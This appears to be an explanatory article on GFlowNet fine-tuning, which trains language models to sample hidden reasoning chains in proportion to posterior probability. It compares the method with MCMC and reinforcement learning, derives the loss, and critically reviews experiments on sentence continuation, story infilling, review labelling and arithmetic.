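# Amortizing Intractable Inference in Language Models with GFlowNet Fine-Tuning

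## The problem of sampling hidden reasoning from a language model

GFlowNet fine-tuning trains a language model to write text that nobody has observed, such as the reasoning that links a question to its answer, and to produce each candidate in proportion to its probability. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. In the title, "inference" means working out what is probable given some evidence. It is intractable when an exact answer would take more computation than anyone could carry out. Amortizing it means training a network once to approximate the answer, instead of searching afresh for each case. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author, has since made this kind of learned inference a component of Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts the world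 without pursuing goals of its own.

### Why a middle is harder than an ending

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

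p(w₁…w_N) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_N | w₁…w_N₋₁)

Continuing a prefix therefore takes one run of the model per token. Scoring a finished text takes only one run, which gives every factor in the product.

One of Hu and colleagues' examples opens with "The cat was hungry" and closes with "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry", and the model must write the sentence in between. The model's ordinary probabilities after the opening are wrong for this task, because most natural continuations do not lead to that ending. To choose even the first token of the middle correctly, one would have to know, for each candidate token, the total probability of all the middles that begin with it and then lead to the ending. Computing this requires a sum over every possible completion, and each later token requires another such sum.

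Some language models are trained to fill gaps in text. Lu, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) describe several kinds in *Simplifying the Modeling of Arbitrary Conditionals in Natural Language*: ordinary models trained on text rearranged to put the beginning and end first, diffusion models that start from masked text and gradually uncover it, and models trained to generate in any order. They argue that giving up left-to-right order usually makes a model worse at language, and they propose a design that keeps it. All of these models learn from gaps cut into existing text, but the reasoning between a question and its answer is often not written down, so there are fewer examples to train on.

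### One model for several tasks

Call the beginning or question X, the ending or answer Y, and the missing text Z. Z is a latent variable, meaning something unobserved that connects what is observed. The probability of the answer is then a sum over everything the missing text might have been:

p(Y | X) = Σ_Z p(Z | X) · p(Y | X, Z)

Here p(Z | X) is the prior, the probability of each Z before anyone takes the answer into account. The other factor, the likelihood, is the probability of the answer once Z is in place. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of each Z after the answer is known:

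p(Z | X, Y) = p(Z | X) · p(Y | X, Z) / Σ_Z′ p(Z′ | X) · p(Y | X, Z′)

The numerator of this fraction is the language model's score for Z followed by Y, which can be computed in one pass, but the denominator is hard to compute.

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, so X is the question, Z is the steps, and Y is the answer. In the story infilling example, Z is the cat's meal. Constrained generation aims to produce text that meets a condition, such as containing certain words or scoring highly on a separate classifier. It has no literal Y, so a constraint function c(Z) replaces the likelihood, and the target distribution is proportional to p(Z) · c(Z).

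Hu and colleagues add a less obvious related problem. People who want a model's more probable sentences usually lower the "temperature", which sharpens each next-token choice separately and is not the same as sharpening the distribution over whole sentences. Suppose one opening word leads to a single sentence of probability 0.4, and another leads to three sentences of probability 0.2 each. Squaring the sentence probabilities favours the first word, 0.16 to 0.12, but squaring the word probabilities favours the second, 0.36 to 0.16. To sharpen whole sentences, a sampler again has to sum over possible continuations.

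### Three chains, and then 10⁹⁴

A film review reads "A deeply moving storyline", and the task is to label it subjective or objective. The correct label, Y, is "subjective". Suppose only three chains of reasoning were possible, with these invented probabilities:

| Chain (Z) | Prior | Probability of "subjective" given the chain | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The review discusses the storyline." | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.125 |
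| B: "It praises the film." | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| C: "It expresses a personal feeling." | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.375 |

The products add up to 0.24, which is p(Y | X), and dividing each product by 0.24 gives the posterior. Without seeing the label, the model would write chain A most often and chain C rarely, though A mostly leads to the wrong label and C explains the label best. A faithful posterior sampler writes B half the time, C three times in eight and A once in eight. A system trained to maximize the product as its reward would write B every time.

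The sum is easy to compute with three chains. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible chains of just 20 tokens. A computer that scored a billion billion chains a second would need around 10⁷⁶ seconds. In simpler sequence models, different histories lead to the same state, so the calculation can reuse partial sums. This doesn't work for neural language models because their internal state depends on the entire history. *On the Efficient Marginalization of Probabilistic Sequence Models* (2024) notes that such conditional queries are NP-hard in general, so an efficient exact algorithm is unlikely to exist.

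Sampling is slightly easier than the size of the sum suggests, however. One exact brute-force method is to draw a chain from the prior, let the model answer, and keep the chain only if the answer is Y. In the film example, this succeeds 24% of the time. That may be good enough for short, fairly probable answers, but the method fails when Y is a particular closing sentence, which a model might produce word for word less than once in a billion attempts. It also requires knowing Y, so it cannot help with a new question whose answer is unknown.

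### What the existing methods offer

The easiest approach is to prompt the model with the beginning and end of the story and ask for the middle. This needs no training, and a capable model will often write something sensible. But the request itself changes the distribution the model samples from, and there is no guarantee that the model will sample each possible middle with its posterior probability. The results can also change with the wording of the prompt.

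Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is guaranteed to visit each reasoning chain in proportion to its posterior probability if it runs for long enough. It starts with a candidate text, proposes a change, and accepts or rejects the change based on the ratio of the two scores. The sum that is too large to compute cancels in this ratio. In the film example, if the sampler is equally likely to propose a move in either direction between chains B and C, it accepts a move from B to C with probability 0.09/0.12, or 75%, and always accepts the move back.

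The difficulty is how long MCMC has to run. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, applied it to the sentence-level sharpening described above. Without training, they raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 49.6% to 74.8% on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, compared with 78.5% for the same model after reinforcement learning, and the samples stayed diverse. But sampling this way took nearly nine times as many generated tokens per answer, on every question. Each proposal cuts the text at a random point and rewrites everything after it, which Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a follow-up also titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, identify as a weakness. If a proof commits to induction at token 10 of 1,000, a random cut reopens that choice only about 1% of the time, so the sampler keeps revising one line of argument and rarely tries contradiction instead. They got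 better results by cutting where the model's uncertainty jumps.

The gains do not appear in every setting. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of Karan and Du's sampler on a 4-billion-parameter model, using problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. On 90 older problems, the sampler scored 10%, the same as ordinary sampling. On 30 newer ones, it scored 13.75%, compared with 9.58% for ordinary sampling, a difference of little more than one problem. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

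Sequential Monte Carlo is another way to sample at run time. It grows many partial texts in parallel, dropping the weak ones and copying the strong ones. It suits left-to-right models better than MCMC does because every MCMC edit requires scoring the rest of the text again, as *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) points out. Like MCMC, though, it must repeat its search for each new input.

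Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example outputs, moves the computation into training. It is simple, and with enough samples from the posterior, it would teach a model to imitate that distribution, but those samples are missing. A typical dataset pairs questions with answers and has no reasoning, or has one human-written chain of reasoning per question, which poorly represents a distribution over chains.

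Reward maximization needs a way to score chains but no example chains. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to raise the average reward of the chains it writes, and the easily computed product can serve as the reward. However, this training pushes the model away from the posterior. In the film example, a model that always writes chain B gets an average reward of 0.12, while a perfect posterior sampler gets 0.0975.

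A different problem arises when every correct output earns the same reward. The objective then neither favours nor opposes variety, so the training dynamics determine how varied the outputs become. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*. A solution that is slightly more likely early in training is sampled more often, so it is reinforced more often and becomes more likely still. They compared a 3-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning, across five kinds of task and three algorithms, and its correct answers became less varied in 14 of 15 cases. Frontier models' answers are already highly concentrated. GPT-5.6 Sol got all 1,024 of its attempts at 128 graph-colouring problems right, but 95.1% of pairs of correct answers to the same problem were the same colouring. This result alone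 doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the concentration, because there was no earlier version of the model to compare, so the before-and-after tests on the smaller model are better evidence.

Maximizing reward can also, in principle, lead to sampling from the posterior, although training may collapse before it gets there. Many reinforcement-learning setups add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the optimum is then a whole distribution, proportional to the original model's probability times e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the prior is the original model, the reward is the logarithm of the likelihood, and β = 1, this distribution is exactly the posterior.

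### Amortized inference and GFlowNets

An ideal sampler would target the posterior, as MCMC does, and produce each sample in one quick pass, as an ordinary language model does. Amortized inference aims for both by training a network once to draw approximate posterior samples for new inputs, without a new search each time. Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023) point out in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that, besides being faster, this approach also makes better use of failed attempts. An MCMC run discards most of the information in them, whereas a network can learn from them and guess where to find good candidates it has not yet visited.

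Variational inference is an older alternative to GFlowNets. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) starts from the same sum over reasoning traces and uses variational inference to train a network to propose traces given a hint about the answer. Jain and colleagues object that the usual form of variational inference tends to settle on one or a few clusters of good candidates and miss the rest.

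Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) developed the GFlowNet, short for generative flow network, for drug discovery. In *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, they wanted to propose batches of small molecules that might bind to a particular protein. Their reward was a neural network's estimate of binding strength, which takes little compute but is unreliable. Proposing only the top-scoring molecule is risky because its estimate may be wrong, and proposing a hundred near-copies of it is hardly better. They therefore trained a network to build molecules piece by piece, with the probability of each finished molecule proportional to its reward. Its 1,000 best molecules had an average pairwise similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.59 for an MCMC method and 0.62 for PPO, a standard reward-maximizing algorithm. It also found more than 1,500 distinct molecular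 frameworks with high scores, while the MCMC method found fewer than 100.

The "flow" can be pictured as water. An amount equal to the total reward enters at the start and splits at every choice, so that each finished object receives exactly its own reward. In the film example, 0.24 units enter. Chain A begins with "The", so 0.03 goes that way, and the remaining 0.21 goes to "It", which B and C share. After "It", 0.12 goes to "praises" and 0.09 to "expresses". A sampler that follows these proportions writes "It" with probability 0.21/0.24 and then "praises" with probability 0.12/0.21. Multiplying the two gives 0.5, the posterior of chain B. The flow through a partial text is the sum of the rewards of all its completions, which is intractable for real chains, so a network has to learn the splits. When the objects are molecules, many building orders lead to the same one, and a method that ignores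 this would favour large molecules. Text written left to right avoids this problem because it has only one order.

This scheme also applies outside chemistry. In *GFlowNet Foundations*, Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021) observe that if the reward is a prior times a likelihood, sampling in proportion to reward is the same as sampling from the Bayesian posterior. Diversity then means that each explanation appears in proportion to its posterior probability. This matters for prediction because a Bayesian prediction is an average over explanations, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose chains A, B and C imply that a second critic would dispute the review with probability 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The weighted average is 0.45, but a sampler that only writes B would give 0.2.

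The same paper acknowledges that training such a sampler would be as intractable as MCMC if good candidates followed no pattern, because finding some would not help find the others. But language has patterns, and a pretrained language model has already learned many of them. Hu and colleagues therefore start with a copy of the language model as the sampler and use the original model's score for the question, chain and answer together as the reward.

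## How the fine-tuning works

Hu and colleagues freeze the original model and train a copy of it, the sampler q. In the copy, they train only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices whose output is added to that of the existing ones. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the adapters have 80 million. The two models behave identically before training, so a sampler that receives only the question initially samples from the prior.

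### One training step

In the film-review task, each training step uses eight labelled reviews and 64 candidate chains per review. Each chain is a phrase of at most five tokens that fills the gap in "This review is …, so it is subjective". The reward R(Z) is the frozen model's score for the phrase together with the correct label. The loss measures how far the sampler's probabilities are from being proportional to the rewards, and gradient descent updates the adapters to reduce this loss.

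The sampler generates some of the candidates at its usual temperature and others at a temperature between 0.5 and 2, because a high temperature produces phrases that would otherwise be rare. The rest come from a replay buffer, which stores the chains with the highest rewards so far and replaces the weakest as better ones arrive. Hu and colleagues also add chains to the buffer before training starts. For the reviews, they give the original model a label and prompt it for reasons that could lead to that label. For an arithmetic task, they supply 50 worked solutions.

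The sampler's input depends on its task. For filling in a story, the prompt contains both the beginning X and the ending Y, since both are available at test time. A reasoning sampler has to handle questions whose answers are unknown, so its prompt contains only X. The answer still influences training because the frozen model uses it to compute the reward. This works if each question has one correct answer, since the same question with two different answers would give a sampler without Y conflicting targets. To classify a new review, the trained sampler writes ten reasons, the language model gives an answer after each, and the majority answer becomes the prediction. This approximates Bayesian model averaging, the posterior-weighted average described earlier.

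Hu and colleagues raise the reward to the power 1/T and lower T during training, so the target starts flatter and becomes sharper. For the reviews, T falls from 1.2 to 1, so the final target is the exact posterior. For arithmetic, T falls from 1.1 to 0.5, so the final target is instead proportional to the square of the reward. In the earlier example with three chains, squaring the reward would raise chain B's share from 50% to 62% and cut chain A's from 12.5% to 4%.

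### Deriving the loss

The loss is a version of subtrajectory balance, which applies to GFlowNets in general. Take a partial text s and a longer text t that extends it. Write F(s) for the flow through s, the total reward of its completions. Write q(s→t) for the probability that the sampler, starting from s, produces the tokens that lead to t. The backward probability P_B(t→s) is the share of the flow at t that arrived by way of s. The loss for this stretch is

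loss(s, t) = [ log ( F(s) · q(s→t) ) − log ( F(t) · P_B(t→s) ) ]²

Both products are the amount of flow that passes through s and then t, so the loss is zero when they agree.

This is simpler for text because there is only one way to build a text from left to right, so the backward probability is always 1. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024) make the same observation in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* about any process whose possible paths form a tree.

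The other fact is that the sampler can stop after any token, so each partial text is also a possible finished text with its own reward. The flow that leaves s by stopping must equal that reward:

F(s) · q(stop | s) = R(s, stop), so F(s) = R(s, stop) / q(stop | s)

Substituting this for both flows gives

loss(s, t) = [ log ( R(s, stop) · q(s→t) · q(stop | t) / ( R(t, stop) · q(stop | s) ) ) ]²

Hu and colleagues sum this loss term over every pair of a shorter and a longer prefix in the chain, counting the empty text as a prefix. A chain of five tokens has six prefixes and therefore 15 pairs. With the substitution, no second network is needed to estimate flows, but the frozen model must score the answer after each prefix.

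To see why zero loss gives the right distribution, let s be the empty text and t a complete chain Z. The formula then requires the probability of writing Z and stopping to equal R(Z) multiplied by q(stop | empty) / R(empty, stop). That multiplier is the same for every chain, so the sampler's probabilities are proportional to the rewards, and nobody has to compute the intractable sum. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) points out that balance over stretches of a single fixed length does not guarantee the target distribution, so using stretches of different lengths matters.

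### A case with three outputs

Suppose the sampler can stop at once, for a reward of 1, or write "a" and stop, for a reward of 3, or write "b" and stop, for a reward of 4. The rewards add up to 8, so the correct probabilities are 1/8, 3/8 and 1/2. After "a" or "b" the sampler always stops, so the loss for "a" is

[ log ( q(a) / ( 3 · q(stop) ) ) ]²

and the loss for "b" has a 4 in place of the 3. With the correct probabilities, both fractions equal 1 and both losses are zero. If the sampler gives each output a probability of 1/3, the fractions are 1/3 and 1/4, and the squared logarithms are about 1.21 for "a" and 1.92 for "b". Gradient descent then raises both relative to stopping, and "b" gets the harder push.

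In the same example, the training chains can come from almost any source. If training used "b" ten times as often as "a", the errors would shrink at different speeds but would still reach zero only at the correct probabilities. Training must still include "b", because probabilities of 0.2 for stopping, 0.6 for "a" and 0.2 for "b" give zero loss on "a" even though "b" should have 0.5. The training samples therefore need full support, meaning that every possible output has some chance of appearing.

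This argument applies if the sampler is flexible enough to bring every error to zero. A real sampler has limited capacity and training time, so some errors remain, and the mix of training samples affects which ones.

### Random integers

Hu and colleagues asked GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, for a random integer drawn uniformly between 0 and 100. The model produced some numbers far more often than others. Its KL divergence from the uniform distribution was 3.37, where zero is a perfect match. A model that picked only three or four of the numbers, each equally often, would score about the same.

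After GFlowNet fine-tuning, the divergence from uniform fell to 9.75 × 10⁻⁵. Hu and colleagues' plots use 512,000 generated integers. Even a perfectly uniform generator would have a divergence of nearly 10⁻⁴ on that many draws because the counts vary by chance, so the remaining mismatch is probably just sampling noise.

Reward maximization with PPO taught the model to produce mostly valid numbers but left them highly skewed. If every valid number earns the same reward c and the model writes only valid numbers, the expected gradient is

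Σ q(Z) · c · ∇log q(Z) = c · ∇ Σ q(Z) = c · ∇1 = 0

With no gradient, the skew stays.

While the model still writes some invalid outputs, the gradient is nonzero and can make the skew worse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives how the ratio of two outputs' probabilities changes in an idealized version of this training. The logarithm of the ratio grows at the rate p₁a₁ − p₂a₂, where p is an output's probability and a is the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose two valid numbers have probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, and invalid outputs have the remaining 0.2. If valid outputs get a reward of 1 and invalid ones get 0, the average is 0.8, so both numbers' rewards exceed it by 0.2. The rate is 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08, so the ratio shifts further toward the more common number.

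Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto a few outputs is unavoidable, even when rewards are equal. That seems too strong for this case, because their equation gives a rate of zero once the invalid outputs are gone. The skew would grow for a while, after which the average gradient would no longer change it, though noise from finite samples still could.

A penalty for drifting from the original model would not make the numbers uniform either. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows that the optimum under such a penalty keeps the original proportions among valid outputs, however weak the penalty is. If the model wrote 7 ten times as often as 93 before training, it would ideally still do so afterward. To get a uniform distribution, the reward would also have to compensate for the original probabilities, for instance by giving rare numbers a higher reward. The demonstration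 therefore compares different targets as well as different algorithms, since the GFlowNet's reward specified a uniform distribution while PPO's specified only validity.

### How much of this is reinforcement learning?

Hu and colleagues describe GFlowNets as reinforcement-learning algorithms that seek diversity. They note that their loss is equivalent to path consistency, a method from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which trains a model to maximize both reward and the randomness of its choices. Deleu and colleagues prove in a 2024 paper that the general subtrajectory balance loss and the path consistency loss are the same up to a constant factor.

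Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, show that GFlowNet training and entropy-regularized RL coincide when the reward is the logarithm of R and the weight on randomness is 1. For text, a weight of λ makes the target proportional to R^(1/λ). In a 2021 molecule experiment, PPO produced less varied candidates than a GFlowNet, but Tiapkin and colleagues point out that PPO's weight was below 1 and its reward had no correction for the many ways to build one molecule, so it was being trained toward a different distribution.

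Reinforcement learning with a suitable penalty for drifting from the original model also has the posterior as its optimum, as noted earlier. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that maximizing this objective is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from that posterior. For a log-likelihood reward and a penalty of weight 1, the identity is

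average log p(Y | X, Z) − KL(q, prior) = log p(Y | X) − KL(q, posterior)

Only the last term on the right depends on the sampler, and it is zero when the sampler matches the posterior. In the film example, always writing chain B earned a higher average reward than posterior sampling, but it does worse on this objective. It scores log 0.12, or −2.12, while posterior sampling scores log 0.24, or −1.43.

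Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL*, found the same kind of match for a later GFlowNet loss, which is equivalent to a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2018. The loss's inventors had proposed it as an alternative to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and had reported that reinforcement learning missed some of the clusters in a simple two-dimensional test. Deleu and colleagues traced this to a mistake in the reward. With the reward corrected, and with training samples from outside the current model, a basic reinforcement-learning method recovered the distribution as accurately as the GFlowNet loss did. Bengio is an author of both the original GFlowNet work and this paper.

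The useful distinction is between sampling in proportion to a reward and maximizing it, and reinforcement learning can do either. In practice, common settings often lead training away from the posterior. Hu and colleagues' PPO baseline for arithmetic started with a penalty weight of 0.2, which the software then adjusted. If its reward was the logarithm of the frozen model's score, as their examples of its output suggest, that weight corresponds to raising the score to the fifth power, which gives a much sharper target than the squared reward they used for the GFlowNet.

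PPO trains on recent samples from the model being trained, while the squared loss can use chains from any source. Path consistency can too, so this advantage is not unique to GFlowNets either. Tiapkin and colleagues show that trajectory balance, the form of the loss that uses only complete texts, has the same expected gradient as a standard policy-gradient method when every sample comes from the current sampler. Much of the practical benefit therefore depends on the buffer and the altered temperatures.

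In the three-output example, suppose the sampler stops with probability 0.25, writes "a" with probability 0.749 and writes "b" with probability 0.001. The squared error on "b" is about 48, but the sampler will write "b" only once in a thousand attempts. A replay buffer that contains "b" can supply this error at every training step. However, "b" has to be found before it can enter the buffer, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that exploration remains an open problem for more complex chains.

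This matters more when the sampler cannot represent the target exactly. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) explains that standard reinforcement learning minimizes the reverse KL divergence, which averages errors over the model's own samples, so the model can miss parts of the target with little penalty. The forward KL divergence penalizes these omissions because it averages over samples from the target, but those samples are unavailable.

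*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives a small example of the danger. One candidate model produces valid outputs 93% of the time and nearly matches the ideal proportions among those outputs. Another produces valid outputs 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single valid output. When the KL penalty's weight is below about 0.06, the objective ranks the concentrated model higher. The ideal distribution would rank above both, but the network in this example can't produce it, so training has to choose among the distributions it can produce.

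Sinha and colleagues propose changing ordinary reinforcement learning by dividing each output's reward by its current probability. This removes the advantage of common outputs and makes the correct proportions a stable point of training. Their algorithm estimates the probability by counting repeats within a group of samples. This suits tasks with a modest number of distinct outcomes, but it would do little for long reasoning chains, which almost never repeat word for word.

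### Training the language model on the samples

GFlowNet fine-tuning finds better explanations according to the frozen model, but it does not correct the probabilities that model assigns. Hu and colleagues also describe a way to update the model, based on expectation-maximization, a standard method for fitting models with latent variables. In the expectation step, the trained sampler writes the reasoning chains that are missing from a dataset of questions and answers. In the maximization step, supervised fine-tuning raises the probability that the language model gives to each question, chain and answer together.

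In the film example, the language model originally reaches the correct label with probability 0.24. Suppose it learns to write the three chains in their posterior proportions, and its answer after each chain stays the same. The probability of the correct label becomes

0.125 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0.9 ≈ 0.54

A second round would start from these new proportions and raise it to about 0.71. With a single question, many more rounds would leave only chain C, which leads to the correct label most reliably. Repeating the procedure can therefore remove the variety the sampler preserved. Training on many questions at once would limit this, because the same weights have to serve all of them. Hu and colleagues ran one round, on the film reviews. Another would require training the sampler again, because updating the language model also changes the rewards.

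The procedure also depends on how good the sampler is. If the sampler wrote only chain B, the maximization step would raise the probability of the correct label to only 0.4. Later rounds could not bring back chain C, because the language model would have learned never to write it.

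## What the experiments found, and results on larger models

Hu and colleagues tested the method on four language tasks. For two tasks, they evaluated the sampled text itself, and for the other two, they checked whether the sampled reasoning led to the right answer.

### Continuing sentences and completing stories

In the first task, GPT-2 XL had to write likely next sentences after short passages from web pages, which is the sentence-level sharpening described earlier. Hu and colleagues drew eight sentences per passage, took the most probable one, and measured how much the eight differed in meaning. The strongest baseline was diverse beam search, which extends several partial sentences in parallel and favors differences among them. At low temperatures, the sampler's best sentences were more probable than those from diverse beam search. With five times the computation, diverse beam search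 roughly caught up on probability, but its sentences were much less varied. Probable sentences can be uninteresting, such as the sampler's "Please share." after a passage about a fundraising campaign. Short sentences have an advantage because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1.

In the story infilling experiment, GPT-2 Large wrote the missing fourth sentence of five-sentence stories. Ordinary pretrained models gave plausible stories low scores, so Hu and colleagues first fine-tuned the reward model on a full training set of stories. They then trained the sampler on 900 stories and tested it on 100 others. GPT-4 rated the coherence of the sampler's completed stories at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for supervised fine-tuning, 2.4 for prompting and 4.3 for the original sentences.

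Some of that gap probably comes from unfinished sentences. In the published samples, the baselines' text often stops mid-sentence, while the GFlowNet's usually ends at a full stop. GPT-4's instructions were to lower the score for grammatical errors. Their example of the lowest score was a garbled sentence that also appears among the supervised model's samples.

### Labelling film reviews

The film-review task used GPT-J and only 10, 20 or 50 labelled reviews. With no examples, the model got 51.7% of labels right, about as good as a coin toss. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the spread across runs. The last two rows show results with parts of the method removed.

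| Method | 10 labels | 20 labels | 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples in the prompt | 61.3 ± 6.2 | 61.8 ± 5.4 | 65.8 ± 10.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.3 ± 2.8 | 69.1 ± 0.8 | 89.7 ± 0.4 |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 71.4 ± 1.8 | 81.1 ± 0.4 | 87.7 ± 2.2 |
| GFlowNet, then supervised fine-tuning | 75.2 ± 1.8 | 78.7 ± 1.6 | 89.9 ± 0.2 |
| GFlowNet without seeded reasons | 64.7 ± 8.9 | 68.7 ± 1.7 | 77.0 ± 5.5 |
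| GFlowNet without seeded reasons or voting | 63.9 ± 7.1 | 65.9 ± 2.4 | 75.4 ± 3.3 |

Hu and colleagues highlight a gain of 10.9 percentage points over supervised fine-tuning with 10 labels. This gain, from 64.3% to 75.2%, includes a round of supervised fine-tuning after the GFlowNet fine-tuning. GFlowNet fine-tuning alone gained 7.1 points. Its largest lead was 12 points, with 20 labels, where adding the supervised round made the result worse. With 50 labels, the lead disappeared.

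Most of the advantage depends on the reasons Hu and colleagues added to the replay buffer before training. Adding them requires no extra labels. Without them, the sampler does about as well as supervised fine-tuning when both use 10 or 20 labels, and much worse when both use 50. Using a single reason instead of a vote over ten lowers accuracy by only another 0.8 to 2.8 points. Hu and colleagues tested this only without the added reasons, so voting might contribute more to the full method.

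The sampled reasons explain little. For objective reviews, the most common phrases after "This review is" were "about a factual event" (11.5% of samples) and "describing a factual event" (10.2%). Five of the top seven phrases, with a combined share of about 41%, are different ways of calling the review factual, which is close to restating the label. For subjective reviews, the two most common phrases were "about a movie review" and "about the movie experience", at 26% each, and neither explains why a review would be subjective. The limit of five tokens leaves little room for reasoning. The samples also show that a sampler can spread its probability over many wordings that contain few distinct explanations.

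### Arithmetic with a calculator

In the arithmetic task, GPT-J has to solve sums such as 6 − 0 − 4 − 8. Whenever the model writes an equals sign, a calculator inserts the result of the preceding two-term expression. The model therefore has to plan a chain such as "6 − 0 = 6, 6 − 4 = 2, 2 − 8 = −6". GFlowNet training used 1,000 questions with answers, plus the 50 worked solutions in the replay buffer. The training sums had three or four numbers, and the tests also included sums of five.

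| Method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worked examples in the prompt | 35.5 ± 1.9 | 21.0 ± 1.4 | 10.5 ± 0.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 ± 1.3 | 19.6 ± 2.2 | 12.8 ± 5.7 |
| PPO | 30.6 ± 4.1 | 13.7 ± 4.1 | 5.6 ± 3.1 |
| GFlowNet, 50 seeded solutions | 95.2 ± 1.3 | 75.4 ± 2.9 | 40.7 ± 9.1 |
| GFlowNet, 25 seeded solutions | 48.8 | 56.8 | 24.6 |
| GFlowNet, 10 seeded solutions | 58.6 | 52.3 | 20.2 |
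| GFlowNet, no seeded solutions | 22.6 | 5.8 | 3.4 |

Hu and colleagues write in their introduction that the method beats both supervised fine-tuning and PPO by 63%. This matches its average lead over PPO, in percentage points, on sums of three and four numbers. Its average lead over supervised fine-tuning on these sums is about 39 points, and most of that comes from the four-number sums.

Without seeded solutions, accuracy on three-number sums falls from 95.2% to 22.6%. Hu and colleagues suggest that good chains are too hard to find without them. They do not report whether PPO also had the 50 solutions. If it did not, the last row of the table is the fairer comparison, and PPO does better in that comparison at every length. Accuracy on three-number sums also fell by about ten points when the number of solutions rose from 10 to 25, then nearly doubled when it rose to 50, so results may vary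 a lot from run to run.

The experiments lack a simple baseline: sampling many chains for the 1,000 questions, keeping those that reach the right answer, and fine-tuning the model on them. This would help separate the benefit of the GFlowNet loss from the benefit of the 1,000 extra questions, since the supervised baseline learned only from sequences that already contained the calculator steps.

### Does matching the distribution protect against a faulty reward?

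Hu and colleagues attribute PPO's poor results partly to the reward. GPT-J is bad at distinguishing good reasoning chains from bad ones, even when three worked examples precede each question during scoring. PPO found chains that scored well but never used the calculator. They argue that GFlowNet fine-tuning works despite the faulty reward because it matches the whole distribution, so it does not collapse onto one set of high-scoring chains like these.

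The paper's own examples count against this explanation. For 1 − 9 + 8, PPO wrote "1 − 9 − 8", which has a log reward of −13.17. The correct chain, "1 − 9 = −8, −8 + 8 = 0", has a log reward of −27.75. Taken at face value, the difference of 14.58 implies that a sampler that matched the reward exactly would write the invalid chain about two million times (e^14.58) as often as the correct one. For 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, it would repeat the sum about 11,000 times as often as it wrote the correct chain. Hu and colleagues do not draw this inference, and it rests on only three published examples, but all three support it.

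The sampler therefore probably works only because it doesn't match the reward exactly. The seeded solutions start training among valid chains, so the sampler may rarely come across invalid ones. This may resemble the earlier example with three outputs, where a wrong sampler could have zero loss as long as training never included "b". If the sampler had found the invalid chains, the replay buffer would have favoured them, because it ranks chains by reward. The poor results without seeded solutions are also consistent with this explanation.

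The trained sampler still sometimes skips a number or copies the wrong sign. Hu and colleagues suggest this happens because the reward model scores these slightly wrong chains as highly as correct ones. They report how closely the sampler matches its target distribution only for the random-integer demonstration. Accuracy cannot substitute for this measure, because a sampler that matched the target more closely could well get fewer of these sums right.

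### Later tests that keep the model's own likelihood

Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested models of at most 6 billion parameters. They expected larger models to benefit at least as much.

Sun, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning*, applied the approach to models of 3 and 7 billion parameters that answer questions about images. They kept the central idea of using a model's own probability for the reasoning chain and answer as the reward. Their chains could be about 1,000 tokens long, and scoring the answer after every prefix would have taken too much computation, so they scored it after every eighth token and interpolated the scores in between.

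Exploration was again the main difficulty. When the sampler explored freely, it drifted into meaningless text to which it assigned high probability but which earned a low reward. Sun and colleagues fixed this by comparing each chain with one from a stronger model, such as GPT-4o, and discarding chains whose reward fell too far short. In the arithmetic task, too, the method worked with the help of good reasoning that the sampler had not produced itself.

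The 7-billion-parameter sampler scored 68.4% on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images, and 54.9% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions. Supervised fine-tuning scored 62.7% and 50.6%. Part of the gain came from a new way of choosing the final answer, which estimates each answer's total probability across several chains of reasoning. With the same selection method, the supervised model reached 64.4% and 51.6%, so better sampling accounts for about 4.0 and 3.3 points of the gain. When Sun and colleagues instead picked the single most probable answer, their sampler scored only 62.2% and 47.3%. Combining several chains of reasoning therefore made a large difference, unlike in the film-review ablation.

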